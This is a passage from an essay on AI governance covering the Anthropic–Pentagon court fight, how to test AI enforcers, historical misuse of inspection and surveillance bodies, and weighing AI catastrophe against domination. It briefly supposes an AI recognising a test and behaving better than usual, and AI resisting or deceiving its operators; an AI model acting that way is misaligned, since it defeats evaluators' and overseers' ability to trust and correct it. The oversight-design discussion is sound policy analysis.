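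On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do work the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the government could punish other companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. By 20 November,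 the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept its limits, but they applied only to Claude. The department could still look for a supplier that would accept its terms. One company's refusal therefore could not prevent mass surveillance unless its competitors refused too, and they have now seen that refusing can harm a company.

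The court's reasoning is a bigger obstacle to AI enforcers that can refuse orders. The court accepted that a company's ability to make its AI decline some tasks could be a security risk. A government that agrees is unlikely to buy an AI designed to refuse illegitimate orders.

The department's worry is still reasonable. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could secretly change how the army's AI behaved would have dangerous power. An inspectorate would have even more reason to worry if it also had to inspect its supplier. It would be safer for a legislature to decide what an enforcement AI must refuse, publish the rules, and bar both the supplier and the agency from changing the model without outside approval.

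### Testing an enforcer before giving it powers

A government could test an AI inspector by giving it and a group of experienced officials the same several hundred case files. Most would contain legitimate orders, and the rest would contain abusive orders that former officials had written to look routine. If the AI refused the abusive orders at least as often as the officials did, without refusing many more of the legitimate ones, there would be less reason to fear replacing the officials with AI. Because an AI might recognise a test and behave better than usual, the testers should also slip some abusive orders into its ordinary work.

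Human officials would still have the advantage that a director cannot retrain them, which a test using case files would not measure. So the government should also ask a team with all the director's powers to try to make the AI obey. The team could reword an order, divide it into harmless-looking steps, or install a different model. The testers should count how many people outside the team had to cooperate. If the director and two engineers could make the AI obey in a weekend, its refusals would be a very weak check. If they also needed a judge and officials from another ministry, those people could still refuse.

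## How often protective institutions have been turned to other ends

Nobody has run a worldwide agency that polices AI, but governments have set up many other bodies to protect people from weapons, spies and terrorists. Nobody has counted how many of these ended up serving another purpose. Among the best-known cases, American spies exploited UN weapons inspections in Iraq and American agencies turned foreign surveillance on their own citizens, but the inspectors who look for chemical weapons and the network that listens for nuclear tests have mostly kept to their original purpose.

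### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq kept moving the evidence before inspectors arrived. According to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, in February 1996 the inspectors began using US-supplied equipment to eavesdrop on the people organising this. Time reported that the inspector Scott Ritter also persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide radio scanners, which his colleagues carried around Iraq in backpacks.

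The security units suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so a recording that revealed where they kept documents might also reveal where he slept. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that the United States had monitored his innermost security forces on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, they used UNSCOM's data to pick some of the targets, according to the media-criticism group FAIR.

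American officials admitted receiving the information but called it a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had posed as inspectors without UNSCOM's knowledge, and the White House would not comment on this (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Vest and Madsen (1999) complained that the first press accounts barely agreed on which agencies had taken part or how. There is therefore strong evidence that the United States used the inspections for its own spying, but poor evidence about who planned it and when.

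Nothing inside UNSCOM stopped the spying. The press reported it after the inspectors had left Iraq ahead of the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back. A UN panel then recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees wherever possible, instead of borrowing experts from governments (Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). UNSCOM's successor did this, but it could not start work in Iraq until November 2002. The United States invaded four months later to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

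### Surveillance meant for foreigners

The NSA, which built EternalBlue, exists to intercept foreign communications. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the agency's other activities, including a program called SHAMROCK. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* covers the program's full history, beginning in 1945, when telegraph companies started giving the government copies of international telegrams, including those that Americans sent and received.

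The NSA also searched its intercepts for names on a watch list. In the early 1960s the list covered people such as Americans travelling to Cuba and possible threats to the president. Other agencies kept adding names, and by 1967 the list included opponents of the Vietnam War. The NSA formalised the work in 1969 as Project MINARET. Between 1967 and 1973 about 1,650 American names were on its lists, including Martin Luther King's. Documents declassified decades later showed that the NSA had also watched Senator Church.

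The committee's final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that agencies had investigated many Americans "who were not suspected of criminal activity" and regularly collected information about their politics. This is strong evidence of repurposing because it comes from the agencies' own files and testimony. MINARET ended in 1973, after the Supreme Court ruled against warrantless surveillance of domestic groups. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years, until May 1975, when Congress was already investigating.

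In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires a judge to find probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Section 702 had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When an American writes to one of them, the government collects that message too, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant.

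The FBI has often broken the rules for searching the Section 702 surveillance database. *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) reports that a court opinion unsealed in 2023 revealed 278,000 improper uses of the database. Agents had looked up crime victims, people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. As far as anyone knows, this misuse was less sinister than MINARET, in which agencies put people on a list because of their dissent.

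Searches for Americans have since fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The 2025 figure was a third higher than the year before, an increase the intelligence agencies described in their report as slight. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the totals are incomplete. In 2024 Justice Department officials discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or audited. The department shut it down, but a court reportedly found in a classified March 2026 opinion that the FBI was using a similar one. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, and outsiders cannot check its account of the newer tool until the opinion is public.

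The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, concluded in an earlier report that Section 702 made the United States safer. It also found that searches for Americans created some of the programme's worst risks and were not nearly as valuable as the rest of it (IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*). By April 2026 the board had one member left, because President Trump had pushed out the three Democrats (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

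Section 702 of FISA, a surveillance law, expired on 12 June 2026, while senators of both parties worried about who would run the intelligence agencies. "We don't need a weaponized DNI," Republican leader John Thune said of the director of national intelligence (McDaniel, 2026). Collection continues because the law lets existing court approvals remain in force until they expire, probably in March 2027. In early December Congress had still not settled whether to restore the law or require warrants (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Proposals for emergency powers often include an expiry date as a safeguard, but Section 702's expiry has so far not stopped any of the surveillance.

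### Payment messages and sanctions

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. Banks founded it in 1973 for convenience, not protection. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing records from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorists' money. Newspapers revealed this in 2006.

European politicians objected, and SWIFT moved its European traffic out of the United States. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on American access to the data in February 2010 and accepted a stricter one that July. Europol now checks each American request, and independent overseers can block searches that have no link to terrorism. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had also been accessing SWIFT's data by other means. The European Commission accepted American assurances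 that nobody had broken the agreement.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use SWIFT as a main example in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut its opponents off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

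The limits on searching SWIFT's data did not stop governments from using SWIFT to cut off banks. In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks that were under sanctions, after American politicians had threatened SWIFT. Most of the banks returned in 2016 under the nuclear agreement. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some of them again because the United States had left the agreement, although the EU still supported it and had forbidden European companies to obey the new American sanctions. Several large Russian banks lost access in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

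These events happened in public, so the facts are in little doubt, though people disagree about whether they were an abuse. Many people support cutting off the banks of a country that has invaded its neighbour, and SWIFT's members never promised to serve everyone. But in the 2018 suspension, a European institution acted against European policy because a more powerful government could hurt it, which is a bad precedent for international control of AI chips.

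### The boomerang effect

The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that governments tend to bring home the methods of control they use abroad. They describe this "boomerang effect" in *Perfecting Tyranny* (2014) and later in the book *Tyranny Comes Home*. A government that intervenes in another country faces fewer legal limits there, so its staff can experiment with surveillance and force.

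People who used these methods abroad bring the skills home, and by then they are used to treating a population as something to control. Some take jobs in domestic agencies or set up new ones, which they organise as they did abroad. Equipment developed with money for the foreign war comes back too.

Surveillance methods and equipment used abroad have sometimes later been used at home. Ralph Van Deman worked in American military intelligence in the occupied Philippines, where the army kept files on a large part of the political elite. In 1917 he founded an army intelligence branch in Washington, which was soon watching American socialists, trade unionists and pacifists. In May 2020 the US border agency flew a Predator drone, a type the military had used over Iraq and Afghanistan, above protests in Minneapolis.

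One weakness of the theory is that Coyne and Hall mostly study methods that came back from abroad. An estimate of how often methods return would also have to count those that stayed there. Other causes are also hard to rule out. Coyne and Hall connect American police SWAT teams with veterans of the Vietnam War, but riots, the war on drugs and federal grants would have encouraged heavily armed policing anyway. Methods also spread from domestic police to foreign occupations.

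The sociologist Julian Go compared early twentieth-century American cities and found better evidence that police borrowed from colonial warfare. He argues that the methods came through veterans who saw racial minorities at home as similar to colonial subjects. If he is right, such methods return only if somebody at home wants them and regards some group of fellow citizens as an enemy.

MINARET fits the theory only partly, since the NSA did not need to occupy a foreign country before it began searching intercepted messages for Americans' names. For AI, sabotage poses the risk more clearly than inspection does. A unit that had spent ten years breaking into foreign data centres would have the skills to break into domestic ones, and some of its staff would eventually work for the police.

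### Inspectors who kept to their job

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit declared factories and have verified the destruction of the world's entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors have to protect companies' secrets, and a host can cover equipment or papers unrelated to the treaty. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Nobody has produced a case like UNSCOM's in Iraq, in which a member government ran its own spying operation through the inspections.

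The Chemical Weapons Convention's record is not spotless. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director of the organisation that oversees the treaty, who had been trying to bring Iraq into it. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. American prosecutors also stretched the law that implements the treaty to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had put irritating chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in Bond's favour. Six of the nine justices held that the law did not cover what she had done, while the other three thought it did but sided with her on constitutional grounds.

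The network that monitors nuclear tests has had an even less troubled history. When complete, it will have 337 stations and laboratories for detecting vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and radioactive particles in the air. All the countries that have signed the test-ban treaty can get the data. Scientists have found many other uses for it, including tsunami warnings, whale research and the search for a lost Argentine submarine, but the instruments can't collect political information about individuals, such as how they voted.

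Countries can also withhold their data. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting. The network is hard to abuse partly because it depends on the cooperation of the governments it monitors.

Most nuclear inspections have kept to their purpose too. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that more than 180 countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In nearly all of them, these checks, called safeguards, are routine accounting. The serious accusations that inspections have been misused come from Iran.

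### Iran's accusation

The IAEA knew Iran's enrichment plants well. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, writes that the agency's inspectors had routine access for 23 years and made hundreds of visits a year. The three sites the United States bombed in June 2025 were all declared and under safeguards (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*).

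Three days before the first Israeli strikes, an Iranian intelligence source claimed to have documents proving that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had passed Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of scientists who were later assassinated (TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). But most of what Iran had published was the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency, and it did not appear to deal directly with the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (Ynetnews' *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). Grossi said that the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" of Iran collecting the agency's confidential documents (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*).

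According to Iran International, Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, later made the more specific charge that the first site struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known its location. If he meant the fuel plate plant at Isfahan, the claim is hard to believe, because the agency's reports had mentioned that plant for years. In November 2026 he again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

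No public evidence shows that inspectors gave the attackers secret information. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* points out that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. However, the attackers could have benefited from the inspections without any leak. The IAEA's public reports listed Iran's plants and the number of centrifuges in them. The day before the first strikes, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel reportedly used this to justify the war, although such a finding does not mean a country is building a bomb (*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*).

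RUSI worries that other countries will conclude that openness helps their enemies find targets. Iran seems to have drawn that conclusion, and was still rejecting demands for inspections on 30 November 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026). A register of AI data centres could also be used to find targets, even if every inspector were honest.

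### The Baruch Plan

Fear of domination can also prevent a protective institution from being created. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect every country. The Security Council would punish violators, and no country could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

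The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before inspections began. It was also usually outvoted at the UN, so an authority without a veto would in practice have answered to America's friends. Soviet diplomats objected that foreigners would be able to interfere in their country's economy. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

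Fear of domination doesn't fully explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin had ordered a rush to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have refused any terms, and some Americans were in no hurry to give up their monopoly. But the Soviet objection was reasonable. The United States would have kept its bombs while everyone else opened their mines and laboratories to inspection, and nobody could have made it disarm if it had changed its mind. Plan A avoids this particular problem by having the US and China give up their advantages together.

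### Why the failures are better known

These cases cannot show how often protective institutions are misused, because misuse gets more publicity than routine work. A spying scandal leads to hearings and books, while an uneventful chemical inspection produces only a form. Suppose governments misused 20 out of 100 protective institutions, and the public heard about 90% of the misused ones but only 10% of the others. People would know of 18 misused institutions and 8 others, and would put the rate of misuse at 69% instead of 20%.

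Secrecy, by contrast, makes abuse look rarer than it is. A count made in 1970 would have missed SHAMROCK, the NSA's secret collection of international telegrams, which became public in 1975. Some institutions with no known scandal today may have similar abuses that are still secret. This is less likely for the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, whose data go to rival governments, than for an intelligence agency.

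The institutions also differed in ways that probably mattered:

| Institution | What it can observe | Who receives the details | Power over those it watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban network | Vibrations and radioactive particles | All signatories | None |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | Declared sites and chemicals | Mainly the organisation | Can report violations |
| IAEA | Nuclear sites and material | The agency, which reports to members | Can report to the Security Council |
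| UNSCOM | Weapons sites and, later, secret radio traffic | UNSCOM and the United States | Iraq remained under sanctions and threat of attack |
| NSA | Private messages | One government | Other agencies can investigate or arrest people |
| SWIFT | Payments between banks | SWIFT and, for terrorism cases, the US Treasury | Can cut banks off |

The institutions that kept to their purpose mostly collected information of little use for anything else. They answered to rival governments, which could notice misuse and stop cooperating. MINARET's targets could do neither, because they did not know anyone was reading their messages and could not have opted out. UNSCOM shows that being international is not enough to prevent misuse. It needed intelligence that only a few governments could supply, which gave those governments an opportunity to use it for their own ends.

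But the restrained institutions were also weak. The test-ban network cannot stop a test, and the IAEA cannot close a plant. Perhaps nobody turned them into instruments of rule because there was little to gain by it. If so, their good record is little evidence of how a far stronger agency, one able to shut down a superpower's AI projects, would be used.

The comparison is therefore most useful when made one tool at a time. Counting chips in registered buildings is quite similar to chemical inspection, which has gone well. Searching people's conversations with AI for banned work would be more like NSA surveillance. A remote off switch for data centres would be more like SWIFT, which in about ten years went from sharing records about terrorists to cutting off a country's banks.

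## Weighing the risk of domination against the risk of unsafe AI

Tools that governments might misuse could still be worth having if unsafe AI is likely enough to kill everyone. Suppose the tools would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by *C* percentage points and raise the chance of lasting domination by *D* points. Let *w* be how bad lasting domination is compared with extinction, so *w* = 1 if they are equally bad and *w* = 0.5 if domination is half as bad. The tools are worth having if

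*C* > *w* × *D*.

Here are two illustrations with invented numbers, both using *w* = 0.8:

| | If AI is very dangerous | If AI is not very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Falls from 20% to 8% | Falls from 2% to 1% |
| Chance of lasting domination | Rises from 10% to 18% | Rises from 10% to 18% |
| Benefit (*C*) | 12 points | 1 point |
| Cost (*w* × *D*) | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
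| Worth having? | Yes | No |

If AI is very dangerous, the tools are worth having if domination is less than 1.5 times as bad as extinction (12 ÷ 8). If AI is not very dangerous, they are worth having only if domination is less than an eighth as bad as extinction (1 ÷ 8).

The comparison leaves out ordinary drawbacks, such as slower medical research and less privacy. These matter most if superintelligence is far off, and then even Zvi would oppose Plan A.

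### Caplan's estimates

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the risk of lasting domination in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall in that time, and at 25% if it fell to one.

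The number of countries matters so much because of how earlier totalitarian regimes ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their people starved. Their successors relaxed the system, probably in large part because officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out foreign ideas, but then it falls behind its neighbours and may eventually lose a war to them. A totalitarian world government would face neither pressure because it would have no neighbours.

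Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically and grow out of treaties. Countries might sign a broad environmental agreement, pressure those that refused to join, and set up an agency to enforce it. Environmental rules affect most of the economy, so the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An agency that supervised AI could grow in the same way, especially if AI did most of the world's work.

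However, his figures do not measure the effects of an AI treaty. Plan A would leave every country in existence, so it would lead to his 25% case only if the treaty gradually turned into a government. He also dismissed the possibility that one country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest, because he thought modern communications would soon end its monopoly. Anyone who thinks a six-month lead in AI could be decisive has reason to consider his 0.1% much too low.

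Caplan was not very worried about AI either, and wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. His chapter warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government. But he concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. His argument is therefore weaker against people who have good evidence that AI is dangerous.

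80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime at below 1% over roughly the next century, and calls its calculation highly simplified. Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years is similar, at about 0.5% per century if the risk is constant. Both figures are far below the 10% in the illustrations, but they cover only extreme and very long-lasting regimes. A government that used its control of AI to keep winning elections for 50 years would not count.

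### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

People disagree even more about how dangerous AI is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and remained a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

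Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about that risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), gave 0.12%. Among thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or something similar was 5% on most versions of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

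If the tools halved the risk and *w* were 0.8, these estimates would justify very different increases in the risk of domination:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of AI catastrophe | Largest acceptable rise in domination |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 0.075 points |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 2% | 1.25 points |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% | About 3 points |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 10% | 6.25 points |
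| Concerned group | 20% | 12.5 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would be much less bad than extinction. But the concerned group could accept a rise in the risk of domination more than 160 times as large as the sceptics could, and no plausible difference in definitions explains that gap.

Past accuracy does not show whether to believe superforecasters or subject experts. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Getting a three-year forecast right is also weak evidence that someone can predict the next 75 years.

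Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ widely too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Daniel Kokotajlo expects a narrower milestone much sooner, namely AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. His median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the project has since shortened its forecasts again.

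Some of the experts' shorter-term predictions already look too slow. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a good reason to take the rapid scenario more seriously, although doing well at software does not show that an AI would try to harm anyone.

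### Whether people could recover from domination

Extinction is permanent, but people living under a tyrant might eventually get rid of him. 80,000 Hours names three things that have ended such regimes: foreign competition, resistance at home, and the problem of succession. AI could make all three less of a threat to a dictator. If he had much better AI than anyone else, he could defeat foreign armies and find dissidents early. He could also leave an AI in charge of the army and police after his death, with error correction to keep its goals from changing.

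Suppose permanent domination is as bad as extinction, domination that people escape after a few decades is a tenth as bad, and the chance of escape is 70%. The weight on domination would then be 0.37 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1), and an eight-point rise in the risk of domination would count as about 3 points instead of 6.4. This adjustment doesn't apply to Caplan's estimates, because they already exclude any government that falls within a thousand years.

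The weight could also be above 1. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and 80,000 Hours agrees that lasting totalitarianism could be as bad or worse. This is plausible for a regime that terrorised everyone forever, but much less so for one that banned rival parties and otherwise left people to raise families and enjoy their lives. Caplan also thought that future drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that a regime would hardly need violence. Whether that would be better than a police state depends on how much freedom matters for people who no longer want it.

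### Tools that reduce both dangers

The weight given to domination stops mattering if the tools make domination less likely. Suppose they cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 8% and the chance of domination from 10% to 7%. *D* is then −3, and the tools are worth having however bad domination would be, unless their ordinary drawbacks are very large.

Kokotajlo believes Plan A is like this because he expects an uncontrolled race to leave a few people in command. Forecasts from experts surveyed in May and June give his view some support. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten to stay about the same.

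A slower pace might therefore protect democracy as well as human life. But the survey did not cover what would happen if governments slowed AI with inspectors and off switches, which could also help an authoritarian leader. And an elected government that becomes authoritarian may lose power a decade later. The forecast is good evidence that domination is a real risk without the tools, but it does little to show that the tools would reduce that risk.

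### Buterin's diagnosis

Vitalik Buterin thinks supporters and critics of Plan A disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and how much it will matter. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, he writes that he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He is very unsure which is true.

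The two illustrations can show how sure someone in his position would need to be that AI is very dangerous. If *q* is the probability that it is, the tools reduce the chance of catastrophe by 12*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) points on average. That exceeds the harm of 6.4 points when *q* is above about 49%. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the harm would be 3.2 points and the threshold 20%.

Séb Krier disagrees with this kind of diagnosis. He thinks people's reactions depend less on how powerful they expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments. Zvi replies that people who call controls on AI chips authoritarian also tend to deny that superintelligence is coming soon.

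Buterin's explanation fits critics such as Ramez Naam, whose objections rest partly on his doubt that AI can improve extremely fast. It does not fit Nate Soares of MIRI, who takes superintelligence very seriously but doubts that Plan A would work and prefers a full shutdown. Nor does it fit the critic who worried about zero data retention. That critic objected mainly to what governments might do with the equipment, and better evidence that AI is dangerous would not answer that objection.

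### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Buterin suggests that the two sides agree now on events that would justify stronger measures later. His examples are a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25%, and "something involving slaughterbots". If enough of these happened within a set time, everyone would become much more open to slowing or pausing AI. Both sides could accept the deal because critics expect the events not to happen and supporters expect that they will. He also suggests that social media platforms could help people find such deals, though he admits this is probably naive.

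Zvi likes the idea in theory but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone should expect them to keep it. He points out that AI developers have repeatedly rushed past what people once considered obvious red lines. An agreement to be "more open-minded" would be especially easy to ignore, since nobody could prove that a government had broken it.

A legislature could make the agreement firmer by passing a law that takes effect only if an independent panel finds that a trigger has occurred. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but only by voting in public. The panel would need protection from both AI companies and the president, because a company would have reason to deny that its AI had caused a disaster, and a president who wanted the new powers would have reason to blame AI for a disaster it hadn't caused.

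The triggers need more work. High unemployment could have causes other than AI, as it did in 1933, when the US rate reached about 25%. Disasters might also come too late to serve as warnings. In the mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurred, the experts thought there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Combining these medians gives only about a 31% chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5), and Kokotajlo expects AI to replace programmers several years before then.

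Triggers based on what AI can do would give earlier warning. For example, governments could agree to act when an AI completed a year's worth of good AI research without human help. An AI could pass this test and still be easy to control, so the agreement might also require evidence that the AI had resisted or deceived its operators.

### Building the tools early or late

Caplan argues that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because many problems once thought intolerable turned out to be less bad than the attempted cure. Zvi draws the opposite lesson from Covid. He thinks better planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have dismissed it. He also warns that if people refuse to prepare good tools, they will use bad ones when a crisis comes.

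The best time to build depends on how likely late tools are to fail. Suppose someone is 60% sure that AI is very dangerous, and otherwise accepts the numbers in the two illustrations. Building now would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 7.6 points on average (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 1), but its downsides would offset 6.4 of those points, leaving a net gain of 1.2. She could instead wait until she knew which case was true and build only if AI was very dangerous. If late tools had a 30% chance of failing, waiting would also gain 1.2 points on average (0.6 × (0.7 × 12 − 6.4)).

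| Chance that late tools fail | Net gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 points | Wait |
| 30% | 1.2 points | Either |
| 50% | −0.2 points | Build now |

This makes waiting look better than it probably is, because it assumes that clear evidence would arrive before the catastrophe. If AI research sped up as much as Kokotajlo expects, governments might have only months to notice the danger, agree on a response, and install equipment that takes a year or two to develop. They might also skip the safeguards, so tools built late could be easier to misuse and less reliable.

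Governments can, however, build these tools in stages. Testing location checks and network taps before any law allows their use would shorten the delay in an emergency and give a would-be ruler much less to misuse in the meantime. Staging would not help much with tools that are dangerous as soon as they work, such as code that can disable any data centre, because a thief could use the code without a legislature's permission.
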